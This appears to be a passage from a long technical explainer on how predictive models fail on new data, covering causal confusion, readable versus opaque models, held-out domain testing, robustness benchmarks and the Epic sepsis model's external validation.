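In the scanner example, suppose a developer pools patients from many hospitals. Half of the patients come from hospitals where the mark agrees with the diagnosis in 95% of cases, and half from hospitals where it agrees in 50%, so it agrees in 72.5% of the pooled cases. The clinical sign still agrees in 80% of cases at every hospital, so the model now follows the sign whenever the two conflict, and the mark no longer changes its yes-or-no answers.

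The model's probabilities are still wrong at every hospital. When the sign and the mark conflict, the model gives the sign a 60% chance of being right. The true figure is 17% at the hospitals where the mark is informative and 80% at the others. More data from the same mixture would only make the 60% estimate more precise. Adding records from the hospital that will use the model wouldn't fix this either, unless the model's inputs show which hospital a record comes from.

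A model is causally confused if it has learned the wrong cause-and-effect relations. This matters most when people use the model to choose actions, as with the lender's reward for saving. A system designed to lower patients' predicted risk could send them to a scanner that prints no mark, which would lower the prediction without making them healthier. The central banks that pursued inflation to reduce unemployment made the same mistake. A system that chooses actions also creates its own distribution shift, because its choices produce situations that were rare in the training data.

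Large language models seem less exposed to this problem than the scanner model. Their input often reveals the hidden difference, for example by naming the hospital. Their training data includes many descriptions of causes and effects, and developers train them further on the results of their own actions. Current models are very capable despite having started from fixed data, so causal confusion has not prevented competence in general. It is less clear how reliably further training corrects a misleading association learned earlier, especially in situations that the further training didn't cover.

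## Choosing between a readable and an opaque model

After settling on the target and the inputs, the builder has to choose between a readable model, such as a scorecard or a short list of rules, and an opaque one, such as a neural network or an ensemble of hundreds of decision trees. Supporters of readable models often say that these models are about as accurate as opaque ones, and some also expect them to lose less accuracy on new data. These are separate claims, and most of the evidence concerns accuracy on familiar data.

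### The case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that choosing a readable model always means giving up accuracy. The claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful inputs, such as a person's age or number of past arrests. Rudin argues that logistic regression and short rule lists often predict about as well as neural networks and tree ensembles on such data, if it is well prepared.

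One example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 pieces of information about each person. An algorithm called CORELS learned three rules from data on Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The rules and COMPAS have similar rates of false alarms and missed cases. But COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks people could follow it if they were allowed to see it. The comparison therefore shows that the task needs little information, but not that a readable model can match a complicated one.

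In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, the organisers asked entrants to build an opaque model of loan default and then explain it. One team instead submitted a readable additive model, which was as accurate as the opaque models and won a prize.

Short models also lead to fewer clerical mistakes. If staff get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

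To find a short rule list, CORELS minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ · (number of rules).

With a penalty of λ = 0.01 per rule, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule reduces error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard. Older methods add one condition at a time and may end up with 200 conditions when five would be enough. CORELS mathematically eliminates most possible lists, and it found the best one for the Florida data in under a minute.

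A readable model also lets experts check the work. Rudin's team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some of them more than a century old. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. But the engineers could understand the simpler models, and their comments helped the team correct the data and some false assumptions, which improved accuracy considerably. A benchmark with fixed data can't measure this advantage. Experts can also correct a readable model by hand, as the doctor does when removing the points for the scanner mark. But they won't find every fault. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, cites research in which people struggled to spot faults even in quite simple models because they had too much information to take in.

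### Why an accurate model is often a simple one

The theoretical argument starts from the observation that many different models usually fit a table of data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set of a family of models F as

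{ f in F : error(f) ≤ error(best model in F) + θ },

where the error is measured on the training data and θ is a tolerance that the builder chooses. If the best decision tree is wrong about 20% of the training cases and θ is one point, the set contains every tree with an error of up to 21%.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) explains why a large Rashomon set (the set of accurate models) should include simple ones. Suppose every complex model has a simple model within some small distance δ, meaning that their predictions are nearly the same. Then any ball of radius δ centred on a complex model contains at least one simple model. The Rashomon set therefore contains at least as many simple models as the number of such balls that fit inside it without overlapping.

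Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, adds that noise tends to enlarge the set of models that perform about equally well. If people with the same inputs often have different outcomes, complex models fit the noise and do worse on held-out cases. The builder then turns to a simpler family, where a larger share of the models fall in that set.

The argument therefore holds only when the outcome is noisy and simple models can approximate complex ones. Rearrest and loan default seem to meet both conditions. Recognising objects in photographs does not, because the outcome isn't noisy (a picture of a chair always contains a chair) and neural networks far outperform simple models. Simple models here include additive models, which can represent patterns that linear models can't, such as the risk of reoffending falling with age and then levelling off.

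Even under these conditions, the argument makes an accurate readable model likely but not certain. Semenova and colleagues suggest an easy check before searching for one, which is to run several standard methods. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) lists boosted trees, support vector machines, neural networks, random forests and logistic regression as candidates. If they all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large, and a search for a readable model is more likely to succeed.

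None of this shows that the readable model will work on new data. The Rashomon set is defined by error on the training data, and the theory assumes that all the data come from one distribution. Underspecification also remains a problem. If the scanner mark and the clinical sign are equally accurate at the training hospital, both rules are in the Rashomon set and both are readable, but only the rule based on the sign works elsewhere. Readability helps if someone reads both rules and knows enough about the hospital to choose the right one.

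Breiman also warned that two statisticians could fit the same data equally well with different models and reach different conclusions about how nature works. The inputs in a readable model are therefore not necessarily the causes of the outcome.

### How close readable models come on familiar data

Larger comparisons broadly support Rudin on tabular data, though readable models don't usually come first. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested an additive model on TALENT, a collection of 300 tabular datasets with published results for about 30 other methods. Without tuning, the model ranked 11th of 29 for predicting numbers, and 7th of 32 both for yes-or-no outcomes and for outcomes with more than two categories. They also cite a comparison by Kruschel and colleagues on 20 datasets, in which additive models were competitive with opaque ones.

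The results are different for text. Atrey, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off*, predicted star ratings from the wording of Amazon reviews, using 10,000 reviews in each of four product categories. They scored each model's readability by combining its number of parameters with 20 experts' ratings of how easy that kind of model is to understand. Accuracy tended to rise as readability fell, with many exceptions. Logistic regression on weighted word counts was right 48–54% of the time and BERT, an early language model, 54–56%, compared with 20% for guessing. Adding BERT's predicted star rating as an input to the logistic regression gave 54–59%, better than BERT alone in two of the four categories.

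BERT had an advantage here, because its developers had already trained it on other product reviews. Even so, the result suggests that noisy data isn't enough for Rudin's argument to hold. Star ratings must be quite noisy if the best models are wrong more than 40% of the time. But word counts discard word order, so a model built on them may be unable to approximate one that uses whole sentences.

For medical images, Grote doubts that regression or decision trees could replace a neural network that performs extremely well, and prefers hybrids. One hybrid, BagNets, uses a network to score small patches of an image, then adds up the scores. It came close to the best networks of its time on ImageNet. A doctor can see exactly how much each patch contributed, but not how the network computed the patch's score.

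### Curves, lines and trees where there are no data

An additive model predicts a number by adding up one curve per input:

ŷ = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ).

A GA2M also adds surfaces such as f₁₂(x₁, x₂), each of which depends on two inputs. For yes-or-no outcomes, the sum is usually the logarithm of the odds. The model is readable because a person can plot each curve and see how much that input adds to the prediction, whatever the values of the other inputs. If the model includes surfaces, the person has to read those too.

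The form of the curves matters most where there were no training data. Suppose a courier firm has records of trips of 1, 4, 16 and 25 kilometres, which took 5, 10, 20 and 25 minutes. The true time in minutes is five times the square root of the distance in kilometres. The table shows three models' predictions for a trip between 4 and 16 kilometres and for one longer than 25 kilometres.

| | 9 km | 36 km |
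|---|---|---|
| True time | 15.0 | 30.0 |
| Straight line | 13.0 | 34.9 |
| Tree ensemble | 10.0 | 25.0 |
| Smooth curve (natural cubic spline) | 15.7 | 31.3 |

A decision tree divides the distances into intervals and predicts one value in each, so its predictions change in steps, as do those of many trees added together. With no records between 4 and 16 kilometres, the trees typically place the step halfway, at 10. A 9-kilometre trip therefore gets the prediction for 4 kilometres, and every trip over 25 kilometres gets the prediction for 25. The straight line has the same slope everywhere. A spline joins short polynomial pieces smoothly, so it crosses the gap without a step. This spline continues in a straight line beyond the last record, but other kinds can bend sharply there.

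The spline does well because the true relation is smooth. If every trip of about 9 kilometres crossed a congested bridge, all three models would be wrong. Readability doesn't explain the spline's advantage. An opaque model that produces smooth functions could predict equally well in the gap, and the explainable boosting machine, a popular kind of additive model, builds its curves from trees and so produces the same steps as trees do.

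Additive models can also help when the training data lacks some combinations of inputs. Suppose a trip normally takes 20 minutes, or 24 in the rain, or 26 in the rush hour, and the firm has no records of rainy rush hours. An additive model adds both delays and predicts 30 minutes. A tree that splits on rush hour first has only dry rush-hour trips to go by, so it predicts 26. The additive model needs data on each input, but not on every combination of inputs. Dimitriadis and colleagues give this as a reason to expect additive models to cope better with gaps. But if rain makes rush-hour delays much worse, 30 minutes is also too low. A GA2M could represent that interaction with a surface, but without records of rainy rush hours it couldn't learn that part of the surface.

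### Forty datasets with a region cut out

LightGBM, a tree-based method, lost 19% of its accuracy when inputs were missing. Dimitriadis and colleagues tested whether a spline-based GA2M copes better. Their model uses a mixture of straight-line terms, linear splines and cubic splines for every input and every pair of inputs, at three levels of detail.

The researchers started with the 48 TALENT datasets in which the outcome and all the inputs are numbers, and produced usable cuts for 40. For each dataset, a search program chose a connected region inside the data, moved its records to the test set and trained a simple learner on the rest. It then adjusted the region to make the learner's predictions there as bad as possible. The learner was nearest neighbours, which predicts from the most similar training records, for 28 datasets and a support vector machine for the other 12. They repeated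 the search five times per dataset and kept the cuts in the lowest third of the learner's range of scores.

The researchers then trained both models on data from outside each region and tested them on data from inside it. They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a model explains. R² is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for one that always predicts the average, and negative, with no lower limit, for one that does worse than that.

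They left out datasets for three reasons:

- Both models scored below 0 inside the region, so both had failed (12 datasets).
- Neither model scored above 0.5 on familiar data (six datasets, three of which also met the previous condition).
- Both models scored above 0.9 inside the region, so the cut had made little difference (three datasets).

On the remaining 22 datasets, the spline model's R² fell by 0.247 less than LightGBM's on average, with a 95% interval from 0.048 to 0.488. Its R² fell less on 18 of the 22. If the two methods were equally good and the datasets were independent, the spline model would have the smaller drop on at least 18 about 0.2% of the time. The spline model also scored higher inside the region on 16 of the 22, and that score matters more to a builder than the size of the drop.

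The table gives R² on familiar data and inside the region for some of the datasets. The researchers left the last dataset out of the comparison.

| Dataset | Spline GA2M | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop prices | 0.67 → −0.01 | 0.65 → −2.36 |
| Treasury | 1.00 → 0.90 | 0.99 → −0.28 |
| Concrete strength | 0.93 → 0.75 | 0.91 → 0.48 |
| Wind | 0.81 → 0.57 | 0.78 → 0.42 |
| kin8nm | 0.61 → 0.12 | 0.82 → 0.47 |
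| Bias correction | 0.92 → 0.11 | 0.93 → 0.75 |
| cpu-small (left out) | 0.98 → −231.82 | 0.98 → −5.47 |

The average overstates the typical advantage. The median is about 0.12, and laptop prices and Treasury account for 62% of the total. Without those two, the average falls to about 0.10. The laptop result comes from only three cuts, and the rule about both models failing should have excluded that dataset too.

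The exclusions also favour the spline model. On cpu-small, its squared error inside the region was about 233 times that of always predicting the average, compared with 6.5 times for LightGBM. It did almost as badly on a related dataset, cpu-act, which the same rule removed. There is a reason to exclude datasets where neither model was useful, but a wildly wrong prediction can do more harm than a poor one. The spline model lost less on only six of the 18 excluded datasets. Across all 40 original datasets, it lost less on 24, and a result at least that good would occur by chance about one time in seven.

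The choice of regions might also have favoured the spline model, though this doesn't seem to explain the result. Nearest neighbours fills a gap with values from its edges, much as trees do, so LightGBM may also predict poorly in regions where nearest neighbours does. But the spline model also lost less on five of the six remaining datasets where the search used a support vector machine instead.

The experiment is moderate evidence that this spline model handles gaps better than LightGBM when both can still predict something, but it also shows that the spline model occasionally fails much worse. It doesn't show why, because the spline model was compared only with LightGBM, which differs from it in both smoothness and additivity. To separate the two, researchers would have to add a smooth opaque model and an additive model built from step functions.

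The test also covers only gaps in the inputs and leaves the relation between inputs and outcome unchanged. Most of the large losses that Liu and colleagues found in tabular data came from changes in that relation, which a smooth curve does not protect against. Tests on real shifts, such as the 15 prediction tasks in the TableShift collection, would be more informative for most model builders.

Finally, the winning model is barely readable. With 20 inputs, it has 20 curves and 190 surfaces, one for each pair of inputs. Earlier GA2Ms kept only the most useful pairs, but a version with curves alone did worse in the researchers' trials. The researchers still found the plots useful. When they drew each curve over a count of the training records, they noticed pronounced bends where there were no data, for example in the effect of a chemical additive on the strength of concrete. Anyone who sees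 such a bend knows not to trust the model there.

### Differences among readable models

Readable models also differ from each other on new data. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets, 137 with numerical outcomes and 79 with yes-or-no ones. To create a shift in the numerical datasets, they ranked the examples by outcome, trained on three quarters of the ranking and tested on the remaining quarter. For yes-or-no outcomes, they changed how common each answer was by up to a factor of two.

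With numerical outcomes, the same three methods still ranked highest: explainable boosting machines, another additive model built from neural networks, and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. Decision trees fell in the ranking, as did a regression that includes powers and products of the inputs. Linear regression with a penalty that removes weak inputs (LASSO) held up better. Trees fell because they predict averages of training outcomes. If the most expensive quarter of houses is missing from training, a tree can't predict a price above those it has seen, but a linear model can. With yes-or-no outcomes, the rankings overlapped too much to show a clear order.

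Billa and colleagues tested no opaque model, so their results can't show whether readable models as a group lose less performance on new data. They do show that readable models differ in robustness. Making a model smaller can also lengthen training. An algorithm that searches for the best small decision tree took about 100 times as long as the ordinary method, and its trees were about as accurate.

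### Text models that show which words they used

Older work tried to make neural networks for text partly readable with select-then-predict models, which first pick out some of the words and then classify the text from those words alone. A reader can see which words the classifier received, but not how it used them. One might hope that such a model would ignore incidental wording and so work better on other kinds of text.

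Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, tested this with film, restaurant and product reviews. They trained models on one collection and tested them on two others, for 12 pairs of training and test collections. One design, HardKuma, learns to select words and classify the text at the same time. In nine of the 12 pairs, its score on the new collection was not significantly different from that of a similar network given the full text. The other design, FRESH, selects words using the importance scores of a network already trained on the full text. Its score was not significantly different from the full-text network's in five of the 12 pairs.

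Finding no significant difference after five training runs is weak evidence that two models are equally good, and some of the losses were large. When trained on Yelp reviews and tested on IMDB film reviews, HardKuma scored 73.3 out of 100, compared with 84.5 for the full-text network. One version of FRESH scored 59.3 instead of 86.8 on another set of film reviews. HardKuma's score fell by less than the full-text network's in six of the 12 pairs, so selecting words did not consistently reduce the drop. These networks are tiny by current standards, so the result may not apply to modern language models.

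### Comparing the two before choosing

Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use an opaque model if a readable one performs equally well. A weaker proposal would only require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Many builders never try a readable model, and either rule would make them try one.

Both rules depend on where the builder measures performance, because two models that score equally at the training hospital may score differently elsewhere. A hospital considering an opaque model could therefore ask for both models' scores on patients from a hospital that supplied no training data. If the readable model does as well there, the hospital loses no measured performance by choosing it, and its staff can check the model's rules against what they know about their patients.

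## Testing a model on data unlike its training data

A score from a hospital that supplied no training data is more informative than a score from a random split, but it describes only one hospital. Builders usually want to know how a model will do at hospitals where nobody has tested it. How well a test predicts that depends mostly on how many hospitals it covers and whether the builder made every earlier decision about the model without using their data.

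### Holding out whole domains

A random split puts patients from every hospital in both the training set and the test set, so learning patterns specific to those hospitals can raise a model's test score. The joint X-ray network in Zech and colleagues' study scored 0.931 on new patients from its two training hospitals, but 0.815 at Indiana. To avoid overestimating performance, builders test the model on whole hospitals, regions or periods left out of training. One satellite-image benchmark trains models on pictures taken from 2002 to 2013, tests them on pictures from 2016 to 2018, and scores each model by its accuracy in the region where it does worst.

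A builder with data from five hospitals can proceed as follows:

1. Set one hospital aside.
2. Train several candidate models on the other four, and choose one without looking at the hospital set aside.
3. Test the chosen model at that hospital, and subtract the result from its accuracy on new patients from the four training hospitals.
4. Repeat with each of the other hospitals set aside in turn, then report the worst drop as well as the average.

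A common mistake in step 2 is to choose the model that scores best at the held-out hospital. If 20 models are equally good but their accuracy there varies by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the best score will be about 3.7 points too high on average. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* describes two legitimate ways to choose. One uses held-out patients from the training hospitals, which requires no additional hospital but may favour a model that depends on those hospitals' practices. The other reserves a further whole hospital for choosing. The paper also cites a finding by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz about the coloured-digit test, in which researchers reverse the relationship between colour and label in the test data. Methods designed for new domains lost most of their advantage when researchers could no longer use the test domain to choose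 a model.

A low score at the held-out hospital may only mean that its patients are harder to diagnose. To check, the builder can train another model on that hospital's own data. If the local model does no better, the change of hospital probably isn't lowering the original model's score much. If the local model does much better, something differs between the hospitals, though part of its advantage may come from shortcuts that work only there.

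### Predicting the drop at a sixth hospital

Suppose the five hospitals show accuracy drops of 2, 3, 9, 1 and 5 points. The average is 4 and the standard deviation is 3.2. If the drops are independent and normally distributed, a 95% prediction interval for the drop at a new hospital is

average ± t · s · √(1 + 1/k),

where s is the standard deviation, k is the number of hospitals and t is 2.78 for five hospitals. This gives 4 ± 9.6, so the model might lose 13.6 points at a sixth hospital or gain 5.6. The margin for the average drop over all such hospitals is only 3.9 points. A report that gives just that narrower range will make the model look more predictable than it is.

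Testing more patients at the same five hospitals barely helps. With 1,000 patients at each and an accuracy of about 80%, the random choice of patients accounts for about a sixth of the variance in accuracy drops between hospitals. Removing that variance completely would narrow the interval from ±9.6 to ±8.8. Testing at 20 hospitals with the same spread in drops would narrow it to ±6.8.

Five drops are too few to show whether the normal distribution fits, but a cruder calculation works without assuming it. If the sixth hospital is no different in kind from the other five, it has a one in six chance of having the largest drop, which here means more than nine points. Both calculations fail if the first five are all large teaching hospitals and the sixth is a rural clinic.

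### When the better model stays better

Most builders can't test at many sites, so it would help if they could reliably choose a model by its accuracy on familiar data. To see whether they can, Miller and colleagues plotted accuracy on new data against accuracy on familiar data for more than 3,000 models, from logistic regression to large neural networks. On several pairs of datasets, the points fell almost exactly on a line. Among 1,060 models trained on a collection of small photographs, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a second collection made in the same way. For the satellite images, it accounted for 98.4%. Changing a model's settings, training it for longer or giving it more data from the same source only moved it along the same line.

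The line is straight only after a change of scale. The researchers convert each accuracy into the number of standard deviations that corresponds to it under a normal distribution, written Φ⁻¹, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. They also give a simple theory of why a line appears. Suppose the inputs for two classes form two round clouds of points. In the new data, the distance between the clouds' centres is multiplied by α and the spread of each cloud by γ. For a linear classifier,

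Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data).

If α/γ is 0.7, a model that is 80% accurate on familiar data will be 72% accurate on the new data. One that is 90% accurate will fall to 82%, and one that is 99% accurate will fall to 95%. Every imperfect model loses some accuracy, but the ranking stays the same.

The theory also covers shifts that move the centres in a random direction. With thousands of input features, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to the direction a model uses to separate the classes, so the shift hardly affects any model. This no longer holds if someone who knows the models chooses the direction, as people do when they game a score. A change in a shortcut has a similar effect, because it hurts the models that use the shortcut but not the others.

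The scanner mark example shows how the line can slope downward. Suppose a series of models follows the mark more and more often when it conflicts with the clinical sign. Their accuracy rises from 80% to 95% at the training hospital and falls from 80% to 50% at other hospitals, a loss of two points for each point gained. *Accuracy on the wrong line* proves that, for linear classifiers, noisy labels combined with many irrelevant inputs can also produce large errors on new data, and reports cases where the two accuracies are negatively correlated.

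In some real data, the linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data disappears. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on familiar tissue images scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95% on images from a hospital absent from training. Namkoong reports in the lecture slides *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts* that in tabular data the two accuracies are correlated only when the shift is mainly in the mix of inputs. Most of the large accuracy losses in tabular data come from concept shift, a change in how the outcome depends on the inputs, so builders of tabular models have the least reason to rely on the relationship when large losses are most likely.

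If a builder has no data from the new site, choosing the model that scores best on familiar data is a sensible default, unless she suspects a strong shortcut or a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome. If she has results from several older models at the new site, she can plot those scores against the models' scores on familiar data and check whether the points fall near a line before relying on that relationship.

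### When models tie on the standard test

The line also can't distinguish between models with equal scores. D'Amour and colleagues, whose identically built image classifiers differed in accuracy on pixelated photographs, repeated the experiment with BERT. They trained it from scratch five times, then adapted each copy 20 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The 100 resulting models differed only in the random numbers used in training. All of them scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on standard test sentences of the same genre as the training data.

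In the training data, a sentence that shares many words with another usually follows from it. The researchers then tested the models on sentence pairs where this shortcut fails. The models' accuracy varied far more on these pairs than on the standard test, and its rank correlation with the standard score was only 0.07. Results on one such test were also mostly a poor guide to results on another. For instance, a model that handled spelling errors well did not reliably handle misleading word overlap.

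D'Amour and colleagues describe three ways to build tests that reveal such differences:

- Split the ordinary test set into groups and score each one. When ten copies of a skin-disease model were compared by skin type, they varied more for one of the darker types than chance would easily explain, though the evidence was weak.
- Change the whole test set, for example by using a different camera.
- Alter single cases in a way that should not change the answer, such as replacing "a man" with "a woman", and check whether the output changes.

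Each of these tests requires someone to guess in advance what might go wrong. A readable model can help, because its inputs suggest what to alter. The results also apply only to the trained copy that was tested, so a hospital that retrains its model has to run the tests again, even if it uses the same code and nearly the same data.

### Ordinary training as the baseline

Researchers have proposed many training methods to prepare models for new domains, but these methods have not consistently beaten ordinary training in held-out tests. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released DomainBed, which compared 15 methods on seven collections of images. In one collection, a model might train on photographs, paintings and cartoons and be tested on sketches of the same kinds of object. According to *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, no method consistently did significantly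 better than ordinary training on the pooled data. A later benchmark, WILDS, tested two of the methods on seven datasets chosen to be more realistic, and neither beat ordinary training on any of them. On the tissue images, both were more than ten points less accurate than ordinary training. The clinical study tested seven such methods on chest X-rays from four sites and found no consistent gain.

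Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) ran the same kind of test on tabular data in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. They assembled 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, held out a domain in each, and compared 19 methods, all tuned only on the training domains. The table shows the shift gap, in points of accuracy, for the best ordinary boosted-tree model on some of the tasks.

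| Prediction | What separates the domains | Shift gap |
|---|---|---|
| Student answers the next question correctly | School | −34.5 |
| Borrower repays a home-equity loan | Outside estimate of risk | −22.6 |
| Person has public health insurance | Disability | −14.5 |
| Patient develops sepsis within six hours | Length of stay | −6.1 |
| Person has diabetes | Race | −4.5 |
| Person voted | Region | −2.6 |
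| Income of at least $56,000 | Region | −1.3 |

The researchers included only tasks with a significant gap, so these gaps don't show how often models fail. The tasks are a hard test for methods designed to be robust, and none of those methods consistently beat boosted trees. Some had smaller gaps, but mainly because they were less accurate on familiar data. Since a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean better performance on new data, a builder should compare models by their accuracy in the new domain.

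Across all tasks and methods, accuracy on familiar data had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy on new data. This is weaker evidence for choosing models by their accuracy on familiar data than it seems, because it pools the tasks. Tasks that are easy on familiar data tend to be easy on new data too, which alone would produce a correlation even if the ranking of models within each task were random.

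The gap was also larger where the outcome had become much more or less common, with a correlation of about 0.7. Gardner and colleagues found no clear relation between the gap and concept shift, which seems to contradict Liu and colleagues' finding that concept shift dominates. But the two studies used different datasets and attributed performance loss to the kinds of shift in different ways, and a change in how common the outcome is usually alters P(y | x) too. Accuracy can also change just because the outcome has become more or less common, as it did for the causal models that did little more than predict the more common outcome. AUC isn't affected in this way, so reporting both metrics helps to separate this effect from other changes in performance.

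Training for the worst case has not been a reliable remedy either. Distributionally robust optimisation minimises error on the worst population within some distance of the training data, instead of on the training data. Namkoong describes an analysis of 10,000 such models on census data, in which the choice between trees and neural networks mattered more than the definition of the worst case. The method was unreliable even when judged by accuracy in the state where it performed worst. The hypothetical worst populations didn't resemble any actual state, so training for them reduced accuracy to protect against changes that didn't happen.

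Newer results have not overturned this finding. The 2025 revision of Liu and colleagues' study of tabular data reached the same conclusion. Anyone proposing a method for new domains should therefore have to show that it beats well-tuned ordinary training on domains that weren't used to select it.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have often skipped this kind of test. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was a logistic regression with fixed weights, a readable kind of model, but Epic kept it proprietary. Epic developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

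*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported. Patient Safety Solutions notes that the model raised alerts for 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those who had sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

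The disagreement was partly about what to predict, since Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and the Michigan team used a clinical definition. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes are imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The difference between the two scores therefore reflects both a different hospital and a different target. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests.

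Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses boosted trees, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems, all of which had tuned the new one. The new version did better at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original.

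| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC, new version | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score cutoff that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who have sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Each AUC has a margin of error of about 0.01 because the samples are so large. But the formula for a new site, applied to the four AUCs, gives an interval from about 0.71 to the maximum of 1. A fifth hospital therefore learns little about how well the model will work there from more than 200,000 patients treated elsewhere. It also can't copy another hospital's cutoff, because Emory's cutoff of 37 would catch far fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan.

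Wong and colleagues suggest that the differences come partly from the patients. The model did worse at the two sites that were purely referral centres, where more patients develop sepsis after admission and their illness is more complicated. The table counts each hospital stay as one prediction, but the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes. If each score is judged on whether it predicts sepsis within the next four hours, the AUC at Michigan falls to 0.75. At the cutoffs in the table, staff would have to assess 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours.

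Performance at new sites improved when Epic moved from a regression to boosted trees, which seems to count against the view that simpler models transfer better. But Epic changed several other things at the same time. The original model used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so this input worked much like the scanner mark. Epic also replaced the billing-code target and added local tuning. Every site tuned the new version, so the study can't show how well it works without tuning. The alerts may also have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that form part of the definition of sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it is, although sepsis rates stayed at their earlier levels.

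By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### Larger models and more varied data

Many people expect the problem to shrink as models and their training data grow, and for images there is good evidence that it does. According to Namkoong's slides, only larger training data, not new algorithms, has provided robustness on ImageNet. D'Amour and colleagues compared a standard network with a bigger one that had first learned from about 300 million images. On photographs with severely reduced contrast, the standard network was right 9% of the time and the bigger one 46%.

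The variety of the data seems to matter more than the amount. Miller and colleagues found that more data from the same source only moved models along the line relating accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on new data. Training first on ImageNet lifted models onto a different line when the task was to identify animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, but not when the task used satellite images. The researchers suspect that ImageNet shows objects from many angles, which helps with a camera in a new position but not with pictures all taken from above. They also cite research in which networks lost some of this extra robustness as developers adapted them to a particular task. Developers who want to benefit from scale should therefore ask whether the additional data vary in the way the new domain will.

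Scale doesn't remove the need to test individual models. The scores of thirty copies of D'Amour and colleagues' bigger network had a standard deviation of 0.1 points on ordinary photographs but 1.9 points on the low-contrast ones. More data of the same kind also can't supply an input that nobody recorded, such as English proficiency in the Puerto Rican income example, and missing inputs are often the main problem for tabular models.

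Today's largest language models are trained on such varied text that data unlike it is hard to find. One alternative is to test whether they still answer correctly when a question changes slightly. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions for *Humanity's First Exam* that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants, and published only about a fifth of them. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average score fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group.

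Part of that fall is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each try, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The questions are also harder for models than everyday ones, since each group began with a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the 86% doesn't estimate how reliable these models are in ordinary use. It does show that a model can score well on single tries and still be inconsistent, which matters to anyone who wants to automate a task without checking every result.

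The results suggest that scale helps up to a point. The most reliable model got groups right at least once 8 points more often than it got them right consistently, and for the least reliable model the gap was 80 points. Visual perception was involved in 73% of all wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less there than it did with text.

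## Inspecting a model for shortcuts and removing them

A model can do well at a new hospital and still depend on a pattern that will fail at the next one. So developers also check how a model uses its inputs and try to remove any dependence that looks wrong. The strongest case for doing this comes from a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

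*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an American research project from the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting a pneumonia patient's risk of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method that learned readable rules produced the strange rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients.

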